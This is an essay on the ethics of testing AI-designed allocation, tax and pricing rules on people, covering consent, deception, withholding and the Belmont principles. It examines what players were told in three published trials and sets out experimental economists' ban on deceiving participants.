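# Consent and deception when AI-designed rules are tested on people

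## Consent, deception and the testing of AI-designed rules

An AI-designed rule is a rule for allocating, taxing, ranking, pricing or moderating that a machine-learning system produced or applies. Researchers, companies and governments now test such rules on groups of real people, including rules for dividing money among players in an online game, choosing which posts to show first, and setting taxes or prices. These tests raise questions that research ethics has dealt with since the 1940s, mostly in medicine: whether the people under the rule must agree to the test, how much they should know about it, whether the experimenters may mislead them, and who should approve and supervise the work.

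Suppose that 300 households in a housing association share twelve chargers for electric cars, and until now have booked slots first come, first served. The association hands the booking system to a program that has derived a formula from two years of records. The formula moves households up the queue if they unplug promptly and down if they leave a full car on the charger overnight. No person chose that formula; the association only gave the program the target of having as many cars as possible charged each morning.

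Economists call this kind of work mechanism design. A planner sets the rules of an exchange, and people respond to them in their own interest. In a sealed-bid auction, for example, buyers have a reason to bid less than the item is worth to them if the winner pays their own bid, but they do best by bidding honestly if the winner pays the second-highest bid. Theorists can prove such results for simple cases, but even the sale of two items to two bidders had only a partial solution when Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues reviewed the field in *Deep mechanism design* (2025). Machine learning replaces the proof with a search, in which a program tries a rule, receives a score (total earnings, say, or votes from the people under the rule), adjusts the rule and tries again. Researchers have used this method on auctions, taxes and the redistribution of money.

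### Why simulation does not settle the matter

The search for a rule takes far more rounds than volunteers would sit through, so designers usually run it on simulated people. The result is then only as good as the simulation. *The AI Economist*, a well-known example, produced a tax policy for simulated workers who gathered materials, traded and built houses. Tacchetti and colleagues point out that the policy's marginal rates exceeded 50% at every income level and reached 80% for people on lower incomes, which few governments would consider.

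*Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) compared two rules for sharing out a common fund. One was trained on simulated players who maximised their own earnings, and the other on neural networks that imitated real players. New human participants tried both, and 57.2% preferred the rule trained on the imitations. When players started with unequal sums, the rule trained on earnings-maximisers paid out mainly to the three poorer members of each group of four. The richest member soon stopped contributing, and everyone lost out, including the poorer three. When all four started with the same sum, the two rules did about equally well, so the assumption that players maximise their own earnings failed only in the unequal groups.

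In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) found that their simulated players, built to imitate real ones, behaved almost exactly as new human players later did. This is the best evidence for relying on simulation, though the researchers needed several hundred games with real people to build the imitations. Tacchetti and colleagues describe a circular problem in which a designer needs to know how people will act under the new rule but has records only of how they acted under old ones. People may also respond quite differently to an automated system than to a rule made by people. Residents who put up with a queue that their neighbours drew up might try to get around one that came from a program.

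A cheaper substitute is to have language models, the systems behind chatbots, play the people. *Improving Behavioral Alignment in LLM Social Simulations via Context Formation and Navigation* (2026) cites a large replication effort in which such models reproduced about 75% of 156 experiments in psychology and management. Groups that interact over many rounds have been harder to simulate. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested twelve models on a set of classic games. In a game where players contribute to a common pool, eight of eleven models matched the human level of contributions in the first round, but none matched it at the end. Reversing the order in which two actions were listed changed one model's cooperation rate by 58 percentage points.

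Averages can also hide the people who most affect whether a rule works. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) found that one model roughly followed the human average over time in a repeated cooperation game, but its simulated players were too alike. On one network, the standard deviation of individual cooperation rates was 0.170 among humans and 0.069 among the simulated players. The success of a charging rule depends on the few households that overuse the chargers, and a simulation like this would have too few of them.

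Both studies used open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run), which trail the strongest systems, so stronger models may close some of these gaps. However, according to *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), more capable models suit such replications less well, because of an information leak similar to a human volunteer guessing the experimenter's hypothesis. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) takes the sensible view that simulations are good for generating hypotheses and for pre-tests, including tests that would be unethical on people, but do not replace field experiments. The rule must therefore be tested on people at some point.

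### A rule for a group

The rule for the charging queue cannot be applied to one household and not to the next. How long a household waits depends on what the other 299 do, and their behaviour depends on the rule, so a household that declines to take part is still affected by the trial. In a drug trial, by contrast, a doctor can give the drug to one patient and not to another, and a patient who declines is out of the trial. The drug's effect on one patient does not normally depend on whether others take it, although vaccines are a familiar exception.

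In a laboratory game that Koster and colleagues used in 2025, four players drew money from a shared pool and chose how much to put back. When all players received equal shares, the pool usually collapsed, and nobody received anything after that. When shares were based on each player's last repayment, 60% of the pools survived to the end, but none of those games still had all four players taking part. A player could be generous throughout and still do badly because of the other three.

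Experimenters who describe such a trial honestly cannot promise participants any particular outcome, because the outcome depends partly on strangers. Refusing is also awkward, because a household that wants no part in the test still shares the same twelve chargers and must either live under the new queue or charge its car elsewhere. The experimenters cannot put one neighbour under the old rule and another under the new when both want the same charger at six in the evening. They have to compare whole buildings, and the residents of a building will rarely all agree to take part.

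### The terms

The words below have fixed meanings from here on. Each example belongs to the charging trial.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Informed consent | Agreement to take part, which a person gives freely after learning what matters to the decision | Residents read that a program will rank their bookings for three months and that some waits may grow, and then sign up or decline. |
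| Active deception | Telling participants something false | A notice credits the new queue to a residents' committee that never met. |
| Withholding | Leaving out something true that participants might want to know, without saying anything false | The notice announces a new queue and does not mention the program. |
| Disclosure | Telling people that a test is under way, or that the rule they live under came from an AI | The association writes on the booking page that an AI system sets the queue and that the test ends in June. |
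| Debriefing | Telling participants afterwards what was hidden or false, and why | In July the researchers write to every household to explain that no committee existed and why they invented one. |
| Authorised deception | Participants agree beforehand that researchers may mislead them about some aspects of the study | Residents sign a form warning them that some of what they hear about the queue may be untrue until the trial ends. |
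| Ethics committee | A body that reviews research on people before it starts; in the United States, an institutional review board | A university board reads the plan and insists on reserved slots for disabled drivers. |
| Waiver of consent | An ethics committee's permission to run a study without asking the participants | The board lets the researchers change the queue in twenty buildings without asking each household. |
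| Field experiment | An experiment on people in their ordinary surroundings, who often do not know of it | Residents charge their cars as usual while researchers compare buildings under the old and new queues. |
| A/B test | A company's randomised comparison of two versions of a product on its users | The firm behind the booking app picks half of its client buildings at random and gives them the new queue. |

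Much of the later argument depends on the distinction between active deception and withholding information. *What is considered deception in experimental economics* (2022), a survey of economists and students, found that experimental economists broadly agree that giving participants false information is unacceptable. They agree much less about statements that mislead without being false. For example, the association's notice might read "Residents helped to shape this queue". This is true in a way, because the program learned from residents' bookings, but most readers would think somebody had asked the residents.

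Debriefing is meant to help participants understand the study and to remove any harm the deception did, according to a textbook definition on *Principle H*, an Athabasca University teaching page about the American Psychological Association's 1982 principles. But a debriefing in July cannot let a resident go back and make the choice they would have made in March had they known the facts.

### The Belmont principles

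Much of the vocabulary of research ethics comes from the Belmont Report, which a US national commission issued in 1979. The commission named three principles: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. The Department of Health and Human Services publishes the report online as *Read the Belmont Report*.

Respect for persons means treating people as capable of making their own decisions and protecting those who are less able to do so. It requires informed consent, which the commission divided into information, comprehension and voluntariness. The commission suggested a "reasonable volunteer" standard, under which someone who knows they don't need the procedure should learn enough to decide whether to help. In the charging trial, that person would surely want to know that a slow month is possible and that the neighbours' habits will affect it.

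The Belmont Report allows researchers to withhold information only if the study truly requires it, what they withhold carries no more than minimal risk, and they have an adequate plan for debriefing where appropriate. They must never conceal risks to win cooperation, and they must answer direct questions truthfully. Under these rules, the association might stay silent about the program, but if a resident asks whether a computer sets the queue, it must say yes.

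Beneficence is a duty to avoid harm, reduce the remaining risks and increase the benefits. It applies before anyone joins a study, because the commission wanted reviewers to consider whether the study needs human subjects at all. Simulation can help at this stage by identifying bad rules so that they can be discarded before they are tested on people. During the trial, beneficence means attending to individuals as well as averages. A queueing rule that gets more cars charged overall can still leave a nurse who comes home from a night shift without a charged car, so somebody has to watch for such harms and have the power to stop the trial.

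Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who benefits from it. The commission had in mind the Tuskegee study, in which researchers left poor Black men in the rural United States without effective treatment for syphilis so they could keep observing the disease. It warned against choosing people simply because they are easy to reach or manipulate. An association that tried every new queue on its subsidised flats, then offered the refined version to private developments, would violate this principle even if no household came to serious harm.

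These principles fit AI-designed rules less well than their frequent citation suggests. The commission wrote mainly about biomedical and behavioural research, and in a footnote it declined to set policy for "social experimentation", leaving that to a later body. It also separated research, which aims at general knowledge, from practice, which aims only to help the individual patient or client. HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) shows that the Common Rule, the main US regulation on research with people, likewise covers investigations designed to contribute to "generalizable knowledge". A firm that tests two queues only to improve its own app can argue that it is not doing research in this sense.

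### Three settings

How much consent can achieve depends a good deal on where the trial takes place. A paid online game is the mildest setting. For *The Good Shepherd* (2022), researchers recruited 236 groups of four through crowdsourcing sites to play a resource allocation game under different rules. All players gave informed consent, completed a tutorial, and earned a base payment plus a bonus that depended on their results. People in such games know they are in a study, risk little beyond the bonus and some time, and can leave by closing the browser. However, those who leave may never see a debriefing. *On the (Mis)Use of Deception in Web-Based Research* presents evidence that researchers deceive people in online studies with little or no sign of safeguards to ensure full debriefing.

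A platform can run experiments on its existing users without recruiting them. In the best-known case, in January 2012, researchers ran a week-long experiment on about 700,000 Facebook users. They blocked a random selection of posts with positive or negative words from some users' feeds to see whether those users' own posts changed in tone. *Emotional Contagion*, a section of the textbook *Bit by Bit*, describes the outcry that followed because the users had agreed only to the site's standard terms of service and no outside body had given the study a meaningful ethical review. Users can leave a platform, but they lose their contacts and history there, and they can hardly leave because of a test they have not heard about.

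A public service or a workplace is even harder to leave. A tenant cannot easily change landlord over a charging queue, a claimant cannot choose another benefits office, and an employee whose manager asks for volunteers may reasonably wonder what would happen if they refused. The Belmont commission noted that unjustifiable pressure usually comes from people in authority, especially where they can impose sanctions. Participants also have more at stake than a game bonus, since a trial may affect their income, shifts or housing. In 2025 Tacchetti and colleagues reported that practitioners considered AI-designed mechanisms not ready for real-world use, particularly in redistribution and public health. Evidence from paid games therefore needs care when it is used to justify a trial on tenants or staff.

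### Four positions

Experimental economists hold that researchers must never tell participants anything false, chiefly because people who expect lies will stop behaving naturally in later experiments. Psychologists allow deception if, among other conditions, the study cannot be done without it and participants learn the truth afterwards. Defenders of platform experiments argue that if a company may lawfully impose either of two versions of a product on everyone, it needs no separate consent to compare them by assigning users at random. Those who put consent first reply that nobody should be experimented on without agreeing to it, however small the risk or useful the result.

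## What players were told in three trials of AI-designed rules

Three trials tested AI-designed rules on people in paid online games: a vote between two ways of sharing money, a shared pool that players could exhaust, and a small economy with an income tax. Players in the tax game saw the rule on screen. In the pool game the researchers explained some rules but not others, and in the voting game they explained none. The researchers do not report telling players in any of the three games that an AI had designed a rule.

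### A vote between two referees

Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) recruited 4,776 people in the UK and the United States for the three main experiments in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*. The participants gave informed consent and earned up to £8 for 20 to 30 minutes. They played in groups of four. In every round, one player received ten coins and the other three received equal sums of two, four, six, eight or ten coins each, depending on the group. Each player privately split their coins between a personal account, where the coins kept their value, and a joint project, where they grew by a factor of 1.6. A "referee" then divided the project's proceeds among the four players.

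Suppose that Ann receives ten coins and puts in five. Ben, Cal and Dee receive four coins each. Ben puts in all four, while Cal and Dee put in one each. The project now holds 11 coins, which become 17.6. The AI's rule competed against three standard ways of dividing such a sum:

- The strict egalitarian rule pays everyone the same, which is 4.4 coins here.
- The libertarian rule pays all players 1.6 times what they put in.
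- The liberal egalitarian rule pays in proportion to the fraction of their own coins that players put in. Ann put in half, Ben everything, and Cal and Dee a quarter each. These fractions add up to two, so Ben receives 17.6 ÷ 2 = 8.8 coins, Ann half of that, and Cal and Dee a quarter of it each.

Adding the coins that each player kept back gives the result of the round:

| Player | Received | Put in | Ends with: strict egalitarian | Ends with: libertarian | Ends with: liberal egalitarian |
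|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10 | 5 | 9.4 | 13.0 | 9.4 |
| Ben | 4 | 4 | 4.4 | 6.4 | 8.8 |
| Cal | 4 | 1 | 7.4 | 4.6 | 5.2 |
| Dee | 4 | 1 | 7.4 | 4.6 | 5.2 |

Under the strict egalitarian rule, Ben gives everything and ends up with the least, so he has a good reason to stop. The libertarian rule removes that problem but preserves Ann's head start. The liberal egalitarian rule brings Ben almost level with Ann, who may then wonder why she should contribute.

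The AI's rule was a neural network, so nobody can write it as a short formula. It broadly resembled the liberal egalitarian rule, except that it paid almost nothing to players who put in less than about half of their coins. In this round, Ann and Ben would have received nearly all of the 17.6 coins, leaving almost nothing for Cal and Dee.

Each group played ten practice rounds with equal shares, then ten rounds under one referee and ten under another, and then voted between the two referees. The chance of playing four more paid rounds under a referee equalled that referee's share of the group's votes. The AI's rule won 513 of 776 votes (66.2%) against the strict egalitarian rule, 450 of 740 (60.8%) against the libertarian rule and 951 of 1,744 (54.5%) against the liberal egalitarian rule. In the most unequal groups, where the poorer players received only two or four coins, it won 47.4% of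 the votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, which is not reliably different from half.

Players read that their points would depend on their own decisions and those of others. They saw everyone's contributions after each round, and they knew before meeting the referees that they would vote. They were not told how either referee made its decisions, and had to work that out from ten rounds of play. Koster and colleagues reproduce the screens in a supplement to the preprint. One panel showed the "original" earnings with equal shares, and another showed the earnings after the referee had moved coins around. The referees were labelled only "A" and "B", each with its own colour and symbol.

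After the vote, players answered what the researchers call debriefing questions, which covered which referee was fairer, more lenient and so on, but revealed nothing to the players. Oddly, players rated the AI's rule as more transparent and predictable than equal shares, the simplest rule. A referee that followed the equal rule never moved a coin, so its two panels always looked the same, which may have puzzled players who did not know the rule.

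In a further experiment, the AI competed against human referees. The researchers invited 61 former players to act as referees, trained them for up to an hour and paid them £2 for every vote they won. Another 244 people then played one game under a human referee and one under the AI, without knowing which was which. The AI won 62.4% of the votes. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that players might have preferred the human "had they known the identities of referees".

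The human referees took an average of 33 seconds per decision, whereas the program could answer at once. Players might therefore have chosen the AI merely because faster rounds meant more money per hour. To prevent this, the researchers delayed the AI's decisions by an average of 40 seconds, using response times from an earlier group of human referees. But the delay also removed the clearest clue that one of the two referees was a machine.

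A bot that made random choices replaced any player who ran out of time twice. Koster and colleagues do not say whether the other three players learned of the switch. They excluded games with missing data from the main experiments but kept them in the comparison with human referees. According to the preprint, 18 of the 61 games in that comparison lost at least one player. The AI still won 62.2% of the votes in the 43 complete games, so the bots cannot explain its success.

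### The manager of the shared pool

In the 2025 shared-pool game, the pool was presented as a field of 200 flowers, and whatever allocated them was called a "manager". Koster and colleagues call this a cover story, a phrase psychologists often use for a false account of a study's purpose, but here it was only a theme for the game. Players probably didn't believe the flowers were real. The word "manager" was more likely to mislead them, since it usually means a person.

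*Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, shows the screen that players saw at the end of a round. In the example, the manager hands out the whole field, 50 flowers to each player. The player labelled "You" puts back 14, player 4 puts back 28, and players 2 and 3 put back nothing. These 42 flowers grow by 40%, so the field holds 58.8. A manager that gives out flowers in proportion to what each player last put back would next give 19.6 to "You", 39.2 to player 4 and none to the others. Players 2 and 3 would then have nothing to put back, so they would get no flowers in any later round.

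Everyone could see what the manager and the other players had done, but in the first experiment nobody was told why. The AI manager, which the researchers had trained to maximise the total that players took home, still did well. Under it, 65% of the pools lasted to the end, and in 55% of those games all four players were still taking part. Players as a group earned about 150% more than under the proportional rule. When players failed to contribute, the AI manager typically gave them nothing for one to five rounds and then made them a generous offer.

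The researchers then built a simple rule that imitated the AI. It mixes equal and proportional shares, and the weight on equal shares is (*R*/200)<sup>22</sup>, where *R* is the number of flowers in the field. When the field is full, the weight is 1 and everyone receives 50 flowers. The weight is about 0.1 at 180 flowers and almost zero at 150, so the rule is almost purely proportional unless the field is nearly full.

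From the second experiment on, players read a description of their manager before they started. Those under the proportional rule were told, with an example, that they would receive flowers in proportion to their last repayment. Those under the simple mixed rule were told that the manager would give to everyone when flowers were plentiful and favour the players who repaid the most when flowers were scarce. For the AI manager, Koster and colleagues wrote a message that was "intentionally less informative". It introduced the manager's "strategy" but gave only a goal, to offer flowers so that "all players make the maximum amount of money possible".

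That message is true of the group's total, but it can mislead an individual player. The AI's training rewarded the four players' combined earnings, with no target for any one player. A player who went without flowers for three rounds might well have read the message as a promise to everyone and felt cheated. The description of the simple rule was also only roughly accurate. Most people would call 180 flowers out of 200 plentiful, but at that level a player who had put nothing back would receive about four flowers, compared with an equal share of 45.

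With these descriptions, the simple rule and the AI manager produced similar total earnings, and the simple rule divided them more equally. The researchers then trained a new AI manager on more data and compared it with the simple rule, using 80 groups for each. Players earned somewhat more in total under the new AI manager, but the simple rule again divided earnings more equally. In a questionnaire, players clearly preferred the simple rule. They rated it as fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging cooperation, and they were more eager to play with it again.

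### What the unequal explanations do to the result

The researchers found this preference surprising, given how much money the AI earned for the players. But the two sets of groups had read different instructions as well as played under different rules. Before players rated how easy the manager's policy was to understand, one set had read an explanation of it and the other had read only its aim, so their ratings partly reflect the instructions.

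The fairness ratings have the same weakness. When flowers were scarce, both managers cut off players who put nothing back. Players under the simple rule had read that this would happen, so a round without flowers would look like a known penalty. Players under the AI manager were given no reason for the same treatment and could think it was arbitrary or a fault in the program.

No part of the study compares ratings of the two managers among players with equal information. Players in the first experiment received no explanation of any manager, but that experiment did not include the simple rule, and the researchers gave the questionnaire only in the second and third experiments.

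A better test would use four sets of groups, two playing under the simple rule and two under the AI. In each pair, one set would be told how the system works and the other only its goal. The AI's network is too complicated to describe exactly, but the researchers had already identified the main patterns in its behavior. They could have told players that the AI shares more evenly when the field is full, and that it stops giving to players who put nothing back but soon resumes. That would have been about as accurate as the description of the simple rule.

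The design can reasonably be defended because an organisation can explain a simple rule but often cannot explain a neural network, so it makes sense to compare each rule together with the best explanation available for it. A housing association choosing between two charging queues would face that choice. On this view, though, the study shows only that players preferred an explained simple rule to a barely explained AI. They might not have preferred the simple rule if they had known equally little about both, and a better description might have made the AI more popular.

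The earnings are more convincing than the ratings, because the AI managed at least as well with players who knew less about it. But instructions can change how people play as well as what they think. In the fourth experiment, groups played three games in a row under either the new AI manager or the proportional rule. Those under the proportional rule were also told that the field would last forever if everyone kept 29% of each offer, but that a single player who kept more might earn more than the rest. Earnings rose from the first game to the third under the AI and fell under the proportional rule. The extra advice may have contributed to that fall, because it also told players how they could profit from others' restraint. To test this, the researchers would have needed some groups to play under the proportional rule without the advice.

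### A tax schedule on the screen

The human trial in *The AI Economist* (the 2020 preprint by Stephan Zheng and colleagues at the software company Salesforce) used groups of four US-based workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each player replaced one of the simulated workers and gathered wood and stone to build houses for coins. Each game lasted five minutes, during which it collected income tax ten times and divided the revenue equally among the four players. Each session had four games, one under each of four tax systems in random order: no tax, US federal rates, a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, and a schedule the AI had found in simulation.

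Players received $5 plus a bonus of up to $10, which depended on their coins after tax minus a charge for the labour of building. The average payment was $11.26 for about half an hour. Before the real sessions, the researchers built a pool of about 300 workers who had practised the game without seeing anything about taxes.

In the real sessions, the researchers explained the rule to players. A tutorial described how tax would reduce the income from each house and so affect the bonus. The screen showed the whole tax schedule, the player's current rate, the time left in the tax period and the number of houses still worth building before the next collection. Players didn't have to work out the rule from experience, as voters in the referee game did.

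The appendix to *The AI Economist* describes the lobby, the tutorial, the main screen and the closing survey. These descriptions cover the rules, the pay, the controls and a warning not to idle, but they do not mention where any tax schedule came from. Going by these descriptions, a player could know exactly what tax was due on the next house without knowing whether a legislature, an economist or a program had set the rate. The account of the trial does not mention informed consent either.

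The first batch had 57 games and 58 participants, and the researchers re-formed groups between games from whoever was available. They scored each system by multiplying a measure of equality by total production. The AI's schedule did about as well as the Saez formula and the federal rates, and significantly better than no tax. The second batch had 68 games and 57 participants, and each group stayed together throughout. For this batch the researchers report a different measure, an average of the players' results weighted toward poorer players. On that measure the AI's schedule beat all three alternatives by a statistically significant margin.

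These results are encouraging for a tax schedule taken straight from simulation with only the income brackets rescaled, but the trial was small and the strongest result depends on the choice of measure. The researchers also excluded games in which the group produced fewer than 1,000 coins, six from the first batch and eight from the second. Some exclusions made sense because the researchers had noticed connection failures and idle players. But a tax that discourages work would also lower production, so the cut-off could hide some of that effect.

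Some participants also blocked others from reaching wood and stone or trapped them in corners, which the simulated workers had not done. Players could lose part of their bonus this way under any of the four systems, and they could not have learned of this risk from the tax schedule.

### Deception, withholding or disclosure

None of the instructions that the three teams quote is plainly false. Most of the choices that might trouble a participant involve withholding information, which economists and psychologists judge differently. In the table, "full disclosure" means that players received the information in question before it could affect their decisions.

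| Choice | Trial | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Players read how their decisions would earn them money | All three | Full disclosure |
| Nobody explained how the referees divided the coins | Voting game | Withholding |
| A human and an AI appeared as "referee A" and "referee B" | Voting game | Withholding |
| The AI's decisions arrived at a human pace | Voting game | Withholding, close to active deception |
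| Random bots replaced players who ran out of time | Voting game, shared pool | Withholding, if the other players received no notice |
| Players did not know how many rounds they would play, but knew that their pay would stop at a random round | Shared pool | Withholding, which players could see |
| Players read how the simple managers worked | Shared pool | Full disclosure, in approximate terms |
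| Players read only the AI manager's goal | Shared pool | Withholding, in words that could mislead |
| The tax schedule stayed on the screen | Tax game | Full disclosure |
| The descriptions of the screens do not mention who or what designed the schedule | Tax game | Withholding, as far as those descriptions show |

The delayed decisions are the hardest to classify. The researchers said nothing about the referees' speed, so they told players nothing false. But players could judge whether a person was making referee A's decisions only from its behaviour, and the researchers had adjusted part of that behaviour to match a person's. They could have solved the hourly pay problem more simply by holding back every decision, human or automatic, until a fixed time had passed, which would have made both referees equally slow without having either imitate the other.

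The bots raise a similar difficulty, because an instruction that is true at the start of a game can become false partway through. Players in both games read that their earnings would depend partly on the decisions of others. Once a bot took over from a player, some of those decisions were made at random. In the shared-pool game this could cost the remaining players money. A pool that grows by 40% stays level only if players put back about 71% of what they receive, and a bot that chooses at random puts back about half. The other three would see the pool shrink and might well think another player was being selfish.

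Players dropped out of about 10% of the shared-pool games, and the people left in those games had to finish playing with a bot. Koster and colleagues left all of those games out of their analysis, which protected the results but did not help the remaining players. Telling those players on screen that a computer had replaced player 3 would therefore not have reduced the usable data.

The case for hiding the referees' identities is stronger. The researchers wanted to know whose decisions players liked, and if players had known which referee was the AI, some might have voted for or against it for that reason alone. Drug trials handle a similar problem by telling all patients that they may receive a placebo, without saying who will. The researchers could likewise have told players that one referee was a trained person and the other a program, and that they would reveal which was which after the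 vote. Some players would have tried to guess, and a few might have changed their votes, but all would have known they were choosing between a person and a program.

None of the three teams describes a debriefing that told players about the AI. The voting game ended with a screen that thanked players and showed their earnings. Koster and colleagues recorded no names or other identifiers, which protected players' privacy but made that screen the natural place to tell them. The players had already voted, and the researchers used exclusion lists to keep them from taking part again, so telling them then was unlikely to affect the results. The tax researchers had more reason for caution because their workers could return for later batches, but they could still have told everyone after the last batch.

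## The economists' view: never lie to participants

Experimental economists refuse to lie to participants mainly because lies spread doubt about what researchers say. In the voting game, Koster and colleagues could treat votes as preferences only because players believed that voting would affect which referee they played under next. A player who suspected that the researchers had already picked the referee would have had no reason to vote carefully, and nobody could have distinguished that player's vote from a sincere one.

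### Why participants must believe the payoffs

Economists pay participants according to their decisions, so that the experimenter knows what each choice is worth to the person making it. Vernon Smith, a founder of the field, developed this approach, called induced-value theory, in 1976. An experimenter testing a charging queue in a laboratory might promise one student £5 for getting the six o'clock slot and another student £2. Neither has a car, but the promise gives both a reason to want the slot, and the experimenter can see whether the queue gives it to the student who values it more. If the students doubt that they will get the money, the experimenter no longer knows how much either wanted the slot. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) reviews the field's principles and states that a lie about the payoff rule weakens the link between payment and decisions.

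Smith took the rule against deception from the psychologist Sidney Siegel, as Gneezy (2026) recounts in *Experimental methods*. Siegel warned in 1964 that college students were so used to experimental hoaxes that they might not believe a promise to pay them at the end.

Participants also need to believe what experimenters tell them about other people. Hersch (2015), in *Experimental Economics' Inconsistent Ban on Deception*, illustrates this with a 1994 experiment by Robert Forsythe and colleagues, in which senders divided $10 with a stranger in another room. When the stranger had to accept the offer, 21% of senders acted purely selfishly. When the stranger could refuse, leaving both with nothing, none did. Forsythe and colleagues concluded that a wish to be fair could not by itself explain the generous offers, since it should produce the same offer in both versions. But senders who suspected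 that the other room was empty would also have kept more, because they would have had nobody to be fair to. Experimenters see only what participants do, so they need to know what participants believed to infer what they wanted.

Smith later wrote that the real reason for the rule was that deception is immoral, but most economists defend it on practical grounds. Wilson (2014), in *The meaning of deceive*, denies that the rule comes from "any deontic aversion to dishonesty" (a belief that lying is wrong in itself) and bases it on the need for sound inferences. Unlike a moral objection, the practical defence therefore depends on how participants react to deception.

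### Trust as a public good

A public good benefits everyone in a group, including those who do nothing to maintain it. Jamison, Karlan and Schechter, in *To Deceive or Not to Deceive*, apply the idea to participants' trust in their instructions. The argument for the ban then runs as follows:

1. Participants judge how far to believe an experimenter partly from what they know of earlier experiments.
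2. A researcher who deceives them gets a cheaper study, or one that would otherwise be impossible.
3. Participants find out, from a debriefing or from friends, and believe the next experimenter a little less.
4. The next experimenter cannot tell how much each participant discounts the instructions, and so cannot interpret the results.
5. Most of this loss falls on other researchers, so each researcher has a reason to deceive unless somebody prevents it.

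Deceiving participants can save a lot of money. Hersch cites a 1984 study of selfish behavior in large groups by Oliver Kim and Mark Walker. They told participants that exactly 100 people were taking part, when there were only five, because paying 100 would have cost too much.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, ten laboratories recruit from the same subject pool and each runs one study a year. A study with fully trusting participants is worth 100 points to its laboratory. A laboratory that deceives saves 12 points but lowers the value of every study in the pool, including its own, by 3 points.

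| Other laboratories that deceive | Value of an honest study | Value of a deceptive study |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 109 |
| 5 | 85 | 94 |
| 9 | 73 | 82 |

A laboratory gains 9 points by deceiving, whatever the others do. But if all ten deceive, each ends up with 82 points instead of the 100 they could all have had. Players in the voting game faced the same problem under equal shares, where a player got back only 0.4 coins for each coin they put into the joint project. A penalty of more than 9 points would remove the temptation to deceive, and being unable to publish a paper is probably a bigger loss than that for most researchers.

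The conclusion depends on how much damage each deceiver does. If each did 1 point of damage instead of 3, universal deception would leave every laboratory with 102 points, and a ban would make them all worse off. A ban helps only if the damage exceeds 1.2 points. Experiments on the real damage have given mixed results. Defenders of the ban can reply that it is safer to allow no deception, because nobody knows how much a subject pool can tolerate and a laboratory's credibility takes years to build.

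### How economists enforce the ban

No law forbids deception in experiments. Editors, referees and laboratory directors can enforce the ban because they control things that researchers need. The specialist journal Experimental Economics considers only studies that do not deceive participants, according to its page *About this journal*. Authors must submit the instructions that participants received, so referees can check them for false statements. Serra-Garcia (2026), in *Extended Deadline*, invited papers for a special issue of the journal on all aspects of interaction between humans and AI, so a team submitting a trial of an AI-designed rule to it has to meet the same condition.

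Other journals are less strict. The Journal of Economic Psychology, in *About these policies*, accepts deception if the authors explain why their research strictly required it, and rejects any paper whose authors used it without saying so. Since January 2026, the journals of the Econometric Society have asked authors to report any use of deception along with other procedures, according to Theoretical Economics' *Papers with data*, but the society does not ban it. The American Economic Association, in its *Policy for Papers Conducting Experiments and Collecting Primary Data*, normally expects the full original instructions at submission.

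Referees also differ in how they treat deception. Hersch reports a survey by the economist Michał Krawczyk in which 60% of respondents had reviewed a paper they considered deceptive. Of these, 33% would always recommend rejecting such a paper, 52% would count the deception as a major weakness, and 15% would give it little weight. Kim and Walker did get their study published. Collins (2026), in *The AI behind the curtain*, quotes the economist Andreas Ortmann, who wrote in 2019 that the community had been able to enforce the norm reasonably well "until recently". Ortmann, a prominent defender of the ban, is now an editor of *Experimental Economics*.

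Laboratories have more direct control, because they own the subject pools. Under its *Policies and Procedures*, the Experimental Social Science Laboratory (ESSL) at the University of California, Irvine, suspends researchers who break its rules. At Luiss University in Rome, researchers sign the CESARE laboratory's *Code of Ethics*, which forbids them to rig a random draw or trick anyone out of payment. Under its *No-deception policy* (2020), Aarhus University's COBE Lab lets researchers who must deceive use its rooms but not its participants. These researchers have to recruit their own volunteers, warn the volunteers that the laboratory's policy does not cover them, and hide its logo on any borrowed laptops. COBE Lab also gives ethical reasons for its policy, but the rule about logos makes most sense as a way to protect the laboratory's reputation.

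### What economists count as deception

Economists don't fully agree on what the ban on deception covers. Gary Charness, Anya Samek and Jeroen van de Ven studied this disagreement in *What is considered deception in experimental economics*. In 2018 they wrote to 1,554 experimental economists on a public list of authors and analysed 756 responses. In 2020 they also surveyed 445 students from subject pools at universities in Santa Barbara, Tucson and Nottingham.

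Both groups rated seven practices from 1 (not at all deceptive) to 7 (extremely deceptive). The last column shows how appropriate the economists thought each practice would be, on a similar scale, if the research question were important and there were no other good way to answer it.

| Practice | Economists: deceptive | Students: deceptive | Economists: appropriate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using participants' answers in a way they do not know about | 3.18 | 3.72 | 5.19 |
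| Promising random partners each round but drawing them only from a subgroup | 3.20 | 2.88 | 5.00 |
| Getting unpaid effort from people who do not know they are in an experiment | 3.23 | 4.53 | 5.25 |
| Reporting the average choice of "a sample" without saying it is unrepresentative | 3.76 | 3.86 | 4.76 |
| Announcing ten rounds, then adding ten more | 3.88 | 4.18 | 4.75 |
| Relying on participants to misread the instructions, such as "random" for odds of 75 to 25 | 4.78 | 4.30 | 3.70 |
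| Using actors or computers that follow a script, without telling participants | 5.33 | 4.20 | 3.88 |

Economists objected most to hidden actors and computers, while students objected most to taking part without knowing it. One possible reason is that economists worry about what participants will believe in future experiments, while students think about their own time and pay. The economists' other answers fit this explanation, since on average they rated the potential loss of experimental control as a more serious problem (5.44 out of 7) than the ethics of deception (4.68). Opinions varied widely, though, with 20% calling deception very unethical and 6% calling it not unethical at all.

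Only 27% of the students surveyed knew that their own laboratory had a no-deception policy, and only 21% thought it never deceived anyone. This is a practical weakness in the ban, because an honest laboratory gains little trust from participants who have never heard of its policy. Charness and colleagues therefore recommend telling them about it. The student figures call for some caution, because people who disliked being misled may already have left the subject pools.

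### An AI referee without a name

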